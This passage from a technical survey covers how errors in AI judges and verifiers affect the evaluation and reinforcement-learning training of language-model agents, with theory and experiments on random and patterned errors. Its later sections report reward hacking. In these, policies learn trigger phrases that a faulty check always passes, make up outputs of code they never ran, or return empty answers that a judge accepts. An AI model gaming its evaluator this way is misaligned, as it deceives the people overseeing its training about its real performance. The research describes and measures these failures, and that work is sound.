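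Other models show the same shift. As the single-call judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 55% of the hard failures and rejected 9% of the successes. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 passed 35% and rejected 28%, so balanced accuracy barely changed, from 68.1% to 68.6%. The choice of model mattered little on the full OSReward set, where most cases are easier. The six models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ranged in accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%.

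On live Android tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved all three evaluators tested, including a single-pass judge of the final screen. The gains of 1.3 to 2.7 points amount to one or two of 74 attempts, so they are weak evidence of which design benefits most.

### Why a better model may become stricter

Missing evidence is one likely reason, since neither web judge receives the whole record. A model that looks for proof of every requirement will reject a finished task if the proof is not in its input, while a less strict model will accept the task if the agent appeared to be doing it. This would explain why the evaluator that searches for evidence improved with the stronger model, but neither experiment tested this directly.

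An evaluator's accuracy also depends on its instructions. An early version of the Universal Verifier's rubrics contained requirements that the user had never stated, and a more capable model would only have applied them more consistently. For a request to find a concert on Eventbrite and some of the performers' songs on Spotify, the rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The attempt failed with 5 out of 9 under that rubric but passed with 5 out of 6 under the improved one.

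Developers can also correct some excess strictness without changing the model. In one experiment, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 revised the Universal Verifier's prompts. It added a question about whether a reasonable user would find the output useful, and examples of minor faults to overlook. These changes fixed more than ten false negatives.

Some of an evaluator's apparent strictness comes from errors in the labels. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that annotators had first labeled successes, but only 35% of those they still labeled successes after reading its reasoning. At least some of the labels they changed had been wrong, so a model that catches failures the annotators missed will seem to have a high false negative rate.

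### Stronger policies make subtler mistakes

An evaluator's error rates also change when the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 32% of the incorrect solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the team used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once.

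The weaker models' errors were often easy to spot, such as a solution contradicting itself. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

Judges rejected more correct solutions when the problem was hard, because they often worked out their own answer for comparison and that answer was more likely to be wrong. Of the wrong rejections on hard problems, 39% involved a mistake in the judge's own answer. A judge's problem-solving ability therefore helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its correlation with judging accuracy was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% however capable the judge was.

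This qualifies the earlier point that better agents make judges more useful as filters. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 15% to 60%, and the judge's FPR and FNR both start at 0.2. If the error rates stay fixed, precision rises from 41% to 86%. If the FPR instead rises to 0.5 because the remaining failures are harder to spot, precision rises only to 71%, and J falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

The evidence that this happens with computer-use agents is weaker. It comes from checking the judges supplied with three web benchmarks against the Universal Verifier's verdicts. On Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's judge passed 23% of the Fara-7B attempts that the Universal Verifier rejected, and 49% of the rejected GPT-5 attempts. The rate was also higher for GPT-5 on the other two benchmarks. But the Universal Verifier rejects about three in ten successes, and GPT-5 succeeds more often. If the verifier's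 error rates on the outside set apply to both agents, about 5% of the rejected Fara-7B attempts were really successes, compared with 40% of the rejected GPT-5 attempts. Much of the increase could therefore come from the verifier's errors.

Zhang found the same problem in code with two recent frontier models. In an exploratory test, the models assessed wrong programs that a leaky test suite had accepted. They were poor at recognising their own errors but far better at recognising a weaker policy's. The test covered one benchmark of short programs, so the result may not hold for frontier judges in general.

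### A judge no better than the model it judges

A developer might still use an evaluator that is weaker than the policy to reduce human labelling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that this can save little labelling when the aim is to measure a model's success rate.

The usual method has the judge score many outputs while people score a small random sample. The developer measures on the sample how far the judge's average score is from the human one, and subtracts that bias from the judge's average on the rest. The estimate is then correct on average, but it is only as precise as the measurement of the bias. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most

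1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results. In the terms used above, ρ² = J²s(1 − s) / (p(1 − p)).

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. No other unbiased method based on the same random samples of pass/fail scores can do better.

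Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has an FPR of 11% and an FNR of 9% on OSReward. For an agent that succeeds 43% of the time, each human label would be worth up to 2.7 ordinary ones. If the same error rates held for an agent that succeeds 92% of the time, the figure would fall to 1.6. The judge would be right on about 91% of that agent's attempts, but more than half of the attempts it marked as failures would actually be successes.

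Without correction, such a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it marks yes/no answers by comparing them with its own, and several better models correctly answer every question the judge gets right. Those models disagree with the judge only where it is wrong, so the best of them disagrees most often and receives the lowest score.

In tests on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench (a chatbot comparison), using a judge could reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Scores that expressed the judge's uncertainty increased the reduction somewhat, but not above a factor of two for models better than the judge. The limit is higher when judging a task is easier than doing it. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by a factor of up to eight. Some computer-use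 tasks may be easier to judge than to do because their results can be checked in a database.

The theorem is about measuring a success rate and does not limit what a policy can learn from a weak judge's rewards. Bias correction can also still be useful for other purposes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons to find the best few items in a set. Correcting a cheap judge's bias achieved a given recall (the share of the best items found) at lower cost than using a frontier judge. The frontier judge alone found all of them, for about $0.42.

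### Training a strong evaluator on weaker labels

Developers can fine-tune a smaller model as a judge instead of prompting the strongest one available. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that many prefer this because such judges can perform better at a smaller size and resist common biases. But the training labels often come from another model, and if a new base model is stronger than the one that labelled its data, it may learn the weaker model's mistakes.

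Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family:

1. They trained a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a strong model, the student, on the weak model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

The main measure was the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student recovered. If the weak model is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

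Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's label, raised this to nearly 80%. But on the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. Training through a series of increasingly large models had helped with chess puzzles but did not help with these comparisons.

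This was partly because the students learned the teachers' errors. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy on the reward modelling task rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required correct labels. The theoretical bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly imply that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train too long on the teacher's labels.

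Another problem with reward models is that a larger model's advantage over the smaller one that labelled its training data can shrink on other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested the students on the same dataset and on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. In one case the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another.

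Their partial remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's internal representations of a response move away from those of the original pretrained model. It had the best result or tied for it in 41 of 60 comparisons. For students trained on UltraFeedback, it raised their lead over the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But one student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 was slightly better than its teacher on that dataset but 2.61 points worse on Anthropic's. A developer who replaces an old judge with a stronger model trained on its verdicts could likewise see an improvement on familiar applications and miss a decline on others, unless the test set includes applications absent from training.

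## Do random errors in the judge change what is learned, or only how fast?

Random errors mostly slow reinforcement learning down, as long as the judge is more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one. In theory, the policy still reaches the same end point if training continues long enough and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. Otherwise, random errors also lower the accuracy that the policy reaches.

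### How J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues start from a single prompt and a policy whose answers are either good or bad. Let p be the share of bad answers. The judge passes a good answer with probability 1 − FNR and a bad one with probability FPR, so good answers earn 1 − FNR − FPR more reward on average, which is Youden's J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the expected advantages therefore differ by

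E[A | good] − E[A | bad] = J / σ.

Each reward is 0 or 1, so σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the overall chance of a pass:

q = (1 − FNR) − Jp.

To see how the policy moves, let z = ln(p / (1 − p)) be the log-odds of a bad answer. Bad answers appear with probability p, and raising z increases their log-probability at the rate 1 − p. Good answers appear with probability 1 − p, and raising z lowers their log-probability at the rate p. Weighting both effects by the advantages gives an average push on z of −p(1 − p)J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

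dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²,

where t counts updates and η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative here, so its sign decides what happens:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the updates have no average direction and the policy drifts.
- If J is below zero, the share of bad answers rises towards one.

Suppose half the answers are bad and the FPR and FNR are both 0.15. Then J is 0.7, q is 0.5 and σ is 0.5. The advantage gap is 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect judge, so the policy learns 70% as fast.

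A real policy can produce many kinds of good answer. In the fuller version of the model, GRPO gradually concentrates the policy on whichever kind was most common at the start. Random errors delay this but do not change which kind it concentrates on, as long as J is positive.

### How much slower?

The 70% figure applies only while half of the answers are bad. When a policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the correct rewards hardly vary, so a few random errors raise σ a lot. The table shows results for the same judge as the policy improves from 50% bad answers.

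| Bad answers left | Speed relative to a perfect judge | Updates needed relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | (start) |
| 10% | 51% | 1.6 times as many |
| 1% | 19% | 3.0 times as many |

Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as a factor of 1/J, which would be 1.4 here at every stage. However, their equation implies a larger slowdown near the end, because the share of bad answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect judge but only in proportion to 1/t with any false negatives.

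These speeds come from an idealised model with small steps. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, points out that Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. A signal 70% as strong therefore doesn't necessarily produce steps 70% as large.

### What the theory assumes

The derivation assumes constant error rates. If they change, the equation still gives the direction at each moment, but J can change sign. For example, in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a judge's FPR rose to 83% when the solutions came from a stronger model. At that FPR, J is positive only if the FNR is below 17%.

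The theory also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. If it doesn't, J can be positive on average even though the judge passes one kind of bad answer more often than good ones, and training can reinforce that kind. Similarly, a wrong entry in an answer key can lead training to reinforce a wrong answer to that question.

The policy must already produce some correct answers to improve, since dp/dt is zero when p is one. Learning is also harder when successes are rare. If a policy solves a task 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight outputs contain a success. In the other 92%, a perfect judge gives every output the same reward and the policy doesn't change. A judge with an FPR of 0.15 passes some but not all of the outputs in 73% of those groups, and the update then reinforces arbitrary failures. These updates have no consistent direction,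 but they make it harder for the policy to learn from the occasional real success.

Finally, the policy must be free to move. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. The reward then pushes the policy only until the penalty balances it, and a weaker push stops sooner. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derived the same factor J and proved that random errors lower the final success rate under such a penalty, however long training lasts. If s₀ is the original success rate and β the weight of the penalty, the final success rate s satisfies

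ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀)) + J / (βσ).

With s₀ = 0.2 and a fairly strong penalty of β = 1, a policy settles at 68% when trained with a perfect judge and at 50% with the judge from the example above. Rad and colleagues also find that judge errors lower the final level when there is a penalty, so "only slower" describes their theory without the penalty.

### Flipping verdicts on Python problems

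Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped the verdict at random, independently for each output. They trained with GRPO, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

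| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. With J at 0.7, it improved 73% as much as it did with an error-free judge. But training stopped after 1,410 updates, so we don't know whether the runs with a noisy judge would eventually have caught up with error-free training.

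The collapse was also faster than the theory predicts, since a J of −0.1 should have only a weak effect. Rad and colleagues suggest that outputs may have grown longer as the model got worse. The training software gave zero reward to outputs over the length limit, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

Plesner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, they flipped the test results of all 16 outputs in a group together.

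| Share of groups flipped | Average reward late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At error rates up to 20%, the average loss was below one percentage point. The best score during training fell by at most 1.2 points at rates up to 15%. But each rate had only three to six runs, and the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the model became less reliable, solving fewer problems on its first attempt (75.6% at its best, compared with 81.4%), but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts was unchanged.

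Some of the improvement may have had little to do with programming. The model always lost 0.25 points for a missing code block, regardless of the noise. Even with 50% flips, the best score during training averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training, but the average later fell below its starting level.

Flipping every reward in a group together is also a mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage but leaves σ unchanged, so at a flip rate e the average advantage is 1 − 2e times its clean value. Independent flips shrink the reward gap by the same factor and also raise σ when most outputs are good or most are bad. If all 16 outputs are correct, flipping the whole group has no effect, because the rewards remain identical. Independent flips at a rate of 10% mark at least one correct output as wrong in 81% of such groups, and the update then makes those outputs less likely.

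The results fit this explanation. With 10% of outputs flipped independently, Qwen3's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean training. GLM4 9B scored 0.866 instead of 0.905. These comparisons rest on only one or two noisy runs per model, but they suggest that independent errors reduce scores more than whole-group flips, which caused only small losses.

### Are false positives worse?

At the same J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model did better with only false negatives (16.0%) than with only false positives (14.6%). The early stages of training explain this better than the late stages, which they point to, because late in training their equation favours the judge with only false positives. When the model solves 13% of problems, a judge that makes only false negatives passes few of its outputs, so σ is about 0.19 and the advantage gap is 1.56. A judge that makes only false positives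 passes most of them, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast from the first judge. If it solved 87% of the problems, the figures for the two judges would be swapped.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives hurt more than false negatives, with much less noise. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with clean rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

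Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, from 0.05 to 0.5. Some of the results seem to favour judges with fewer false positives, but not all do. With a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.5, the best score was 0.896, compared with 0.878 when the rates were swapped. But with rates of 0.15 and 0.5, the run with more false negatives scored 0.860 and the run with more false positives scored 0.886.

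The team warns against inferring a general preference for precision from this grid, whose design could not reveal one. For each group, the software randomly decided whether to fail every passed test and, separately, whether to pass every failed one. If only one of these happened, all outputs received the same reward, so the advantages were zero. If both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two rates does not change the probabilities of these outcomes, so the differences between swapped cells are almost certainly due to chance. Each cell also had only one random seed.

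Which judge is better for training a computer-use agent can depend on how often the agent succeeds. On the outside set of web attempts described earlier, the Universal Verifier had an FPR of 0.08 and an FNR of 0.31, while the WebVoyager judge on GPT-5.2 had an FPR of 0.28 and an FNR of 0.18. If these errors were random, an agent that succeeds 15% of the time would learn 58% as fast from the Universal Verifier as from an error-free judge, and 40% as fast from the WebVoyager judge. For an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, the figure would be 44% with either judge. A strict judge helps a weak agent because most of the attempts the judge rejects are failures.

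### Why some mathematics results look better

In mathematics, a model has learned almost as well with many of its rewards flipped as with clean ones. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and flipped the rewards of all four answers to a question together. They used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group average. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, but training collapsed when 50% were flipped.

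The noisy run improved almost as quickly as the noise-free run, even though a flip rate of 40% leaves a J of only 0.2, which should make learning far slower. In another experiment in the same work, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. It later fell because the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. This suggests that most of the initial gain came from using abilities the model already had, which required little information about correctness.

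Other models are less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi note that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, although J was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that tolerance depends on how strong a model already is at the task. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated misleading rewards in mathematics, but neither it nor Llama gained from them on difficult logic puzzles. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 do not transfer to Llama or OLMo, another open model.

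Some models even improve when J is zero. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a side effect of the training algorithm, memorised test problems or the model's general strength. A high score after noisy training therefore does not prove that the model learned from the judge.

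Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with learned reward models, and GPT-4o compared the resulting policies' answers. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a win rate 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the policy trained with a 75%-accurate one. The margin was 25 points against the policy trained with a 65%-accurate reward model. The least accurate reward model also gave less varied scores, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

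### More samples per prompt

J and σ describe the average update, but each update depends on a limited group of outputs. Suppose a group contains four good and four bad answers, and the judge's FPR and FNR are both 0.15. The pass rate of the good answers exceeds that of the bad ones by 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 16 of each, the standard deviation falls to 0.13, because it is proportional to one over the square root of the group size. More samples make each update more reliably move in the right direction, but they do not restore the clean advantage gap.

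This works only if the errors within a group are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 24,998 groups of eight mathematical answers with rule-based checkers and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. If n outputs have errors with correlation ρ, they provide about as much averaging as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outputs. Eight outputs then count as 1.7, and 32 would count as only 1.8. One reason may be that answers to the same question often share a format that the checker misreads. Some of the correlation may instead come from differences in difficulty between questions, which Xin did not separate out. Where errors do cluster in this way, extra prompts average them out better than extra answers to the same prompt.

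### The cost of learning more slowly

The noisy judge doesn't change the theoretical end point of training, but developers usually set the number of updates in advance, so they deploy a less accurate policy. In the example with both error rates at 0.15, the number of updates that reduces bad answers from 50% to 10% with a perfect judge reduces them only to 17% with the noisy one. The number that would reach 1% with a perfect judge leaves nearly 4% with the noisy one.

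El Mansouri and colleagues trained models for a fixed length with a KL penalty and found that independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the noise. Part of this loss may come from their training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that clipping, a standard limit on how far each update can move the policy, raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short test.

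Extra updates are especially expensive for computer-use agents because each one requires new attempts at whole tasks. Sun and colleagues priced a modest run of 51,200 attempts. If that many were enough to cut failures from 50% to 10% with a perfect judge, the same reduction would take about 83,000 attempts with the noisy judge.

Training for longer helps only if the errors are random. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with model judges that predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising.

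## When do patterned errors stall or reverse training?

Patterned errors can stall or reverse training when the policy can easily produce the behaviour that triggers them. Progress usually stops early if that behaviour is compatible with doing the task, but the policy can lose abilities it had before training if the behaviour interferes with the task. With many patterned errors, though, the triggering behaviour never spreads, and some have had no measurable effect on what the policy learned.

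### Why repeated errors don't average out

Suppose a judge passes every correct answer and also every answer that contains a certain phrase. At first, 5% of the policy's answers contain the phrase, and 20% of its answers are correct whether or not they contain it. The judge therefore starts with an FPR of 5%, an FNR of zero and a J of 0.95. If the same rate of errors occurred at random, the policy would learn almost as fast as with a perfect judge, because no kind of wrong answer would earn more on average than any other. Here, a wrong answer earns the full reward whenever it contains the phrase.

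Using a phrase that the evaluator always accepts is usually easier to learn than doing the task. If the policy uses the phrase in 95% of its answers, the FPR rises to 95% and J falls to 0.05. Once every answer contains the phrase, all answers earn the same reward, so learning stops and the true success rate stops changing.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when rewards rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier passes, and q the share of those passes that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

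p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong outputs take a larger share of the passes, and the right side is the correctness gained from passing more often. For example, if p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the average reward goes up by 10 points but the share of correct outputs drops from 45% to 42%.

Wrong outputs that the evaluator passes can also become increasingly common, because each kind of passed output affects the policy in proportion to how common it already is. But what the policy learns from correct outputs may also make these errors less likely, and that effect can be strong enough to shrink their share.

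Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot detect the problem from the training record alone, because the rewards, outputs and gradients would be exactly the same if the suspicious outputs were correct. The developer therefore needs another source of information about correctness, such as a careful check of a sample of the outputs that passed.

### Injected errors in an arithmetic task

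Egashira and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the team could build specific errors into the check and still track the true success rate. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% after training with an error-free check. Training lasted 500 steps and used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. At each step, the model generated four answers to each of 64 new questions.

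The table gives the share of correct single attempts on 500 further questions.

| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Error-free | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
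| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The team distinguishes three outcomes besides ideal training. In a delay, the true success rate lags behind error-free training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises but settles at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and patterned false negatives mostly caused delays, although when the check rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The patterned false positives in the table caused plateaus or collapses. These outcomes held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern.

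Patterned false negatives did less harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the check rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But a policy can't always find a way around the error. If a judge rejects everything an agent tries in one application, the agent gets no useful signal there.

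With the near-miss rule, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, so the rewards provided little training signal.

### "Certainly" and "python"

The two trigger words had different effects because the models did more than insert a word. With "Certainly" as the trigger, they opened with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then worked mostly as before. With "python", they wrote a short program they couldn't run and made up its output. In one example, the model reported −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

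Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a pattern t, let Sₜ be the set of outputs that contain it, and let A*(y) be the advantage that output y would receive from a perfect judge. The conditional advantage is the average over that set:

C(t) = (1 / |Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over y in Sₜ.

A pattern's conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the pattern are correct more often than other answers to the same questions. As a rough guide, when 20% of all answers are correct, the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4. A pattern whose answers are correct 30% of the time then has a conditional advantage of about 0.25, and one with 15% correct answers has about −0.125.

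The team tested this with three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5 to 15% of its answers. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a check that passed every answer containing it. Four of the runs illustrate the range:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
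| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to plateaus, even when fairly rare at first. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common they were at the start. "Let me verify" was rare enough to die out as correct answers became more common, while "Reason step by" was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer.

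A conditional advantage of −0.13 is small. By the rough guide above, answers containing "reason step by" were right only about five percentage points less often than average. The collapse came from a more extreme behaviour that emerged later in training. Conditional advantage measured before training therefore indicates which way the policy is likely to move, but not how far. Calculating it also requires true verdicts and a list of suspected triggers, which developers often lack.

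The same trigger can affect another model differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty check did it no harm. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded every answer that contained the word, whether or not it was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was soon writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and its mathematics scores rose. Before training, this model had been right on 61% of the problems where it reasoned in code and 28% of the others, so code was already associated with correct answers. Other models gained little from the same reward.

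An error that occurs only part of the time is harder to exploit. When the word "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger and did almost as well as with an error-free check.

### One-sided errors

The near-miss rule accepted wrong answers on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues also halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This one-sided check initially accepted fewer wrong answers (a lower FPR) but produced worse results, especially for OLMo.

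The likely reason is that a one-sided rule shifts the safest answer to aim for away from the correct one. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy can't yet calculate precisely. If the check accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest aim is 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time, and the safest aim is 105, which is wrong. The one-sided rule therefore rewards a consistent mistake, while the symmetric rule only stops rewarding further precision. Neither the initial FPR nor J captures this difference.

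Using a perfect check once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the trigger still spread to nearly every answer. Because the faulty check then passed everything, it gave no training signal to counteract the one from the perfect check.

These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but policies have exploited similar weaknesses in real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge that too often accepted common openings of a reasoned answer. About 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to return empty outputs that the judge accepted.

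### The dispute over wrong reference answers

A wrong entry in an answer key causes a different persistent error. The judge marks every correct answer to that question as wrong, so its FNR there is 1 and J equals minus the share of wrong answers that match the key. According to the theory for random errors, a negative J should make the policy worse.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless reported large gains from wrong reference answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each training question 64 times, took its most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer was marked wrong. They then trained the model to match those wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it trained on correct answers. Rewarding any answer in the required format raised accuracy by 13.8 points.

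They suggested two explanations. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewards could have reinforced mostly sound reasoning. Rewarding wrong answers could also have worked like a format reward, since the model had to produce a readable final answer to be rewarded.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then cleaned the whole set:

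1. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers to each question.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 and revised the instructions to GPT-5 until they found no more mistakes.

The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions with wrong reference answers. A model trained on these scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model trained with a format reward. The average gap across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

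The model received 149% more reward for wrong answers than for right ones, probably because the wrong answers were the mistakes it made most often. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The model became more confident in answers it already tended to give, and its reasoning got shorter. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Part of the original case still holds after this correction. Shao and colleagues' second explanation fits the new result, because rewarding truly wrong answers helped no more than a format reward did. Their separate finding that random rewards can help Qwen2.5-Math-7B doesn't depend on the faulty data, because random rewards use no reference answers. They attribute that gain to the clipping of updates, which they say favours habits the model already has. During training with uninformative rewards, the share of answers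 that used code rose from 65% to over 90%.

But such gains are poor evidence that wrong labels are harmless, since they rarely carry over to Llama or OLMo2. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data cutoff, correct labels had a clear advantage even for Qwen. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to remove the gain from incorrect labels and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

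Patterned errors are also not destructive in every case. Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments used one model and an especially tempting kind of wrong answer. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models with between none and 90% of the reference answers corrupted. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science, but results for Qwen on graph problems and Llama on mathematics deteriorated once half or more of the answers were wrong. Llama earned similar training rewards however many answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answer key.

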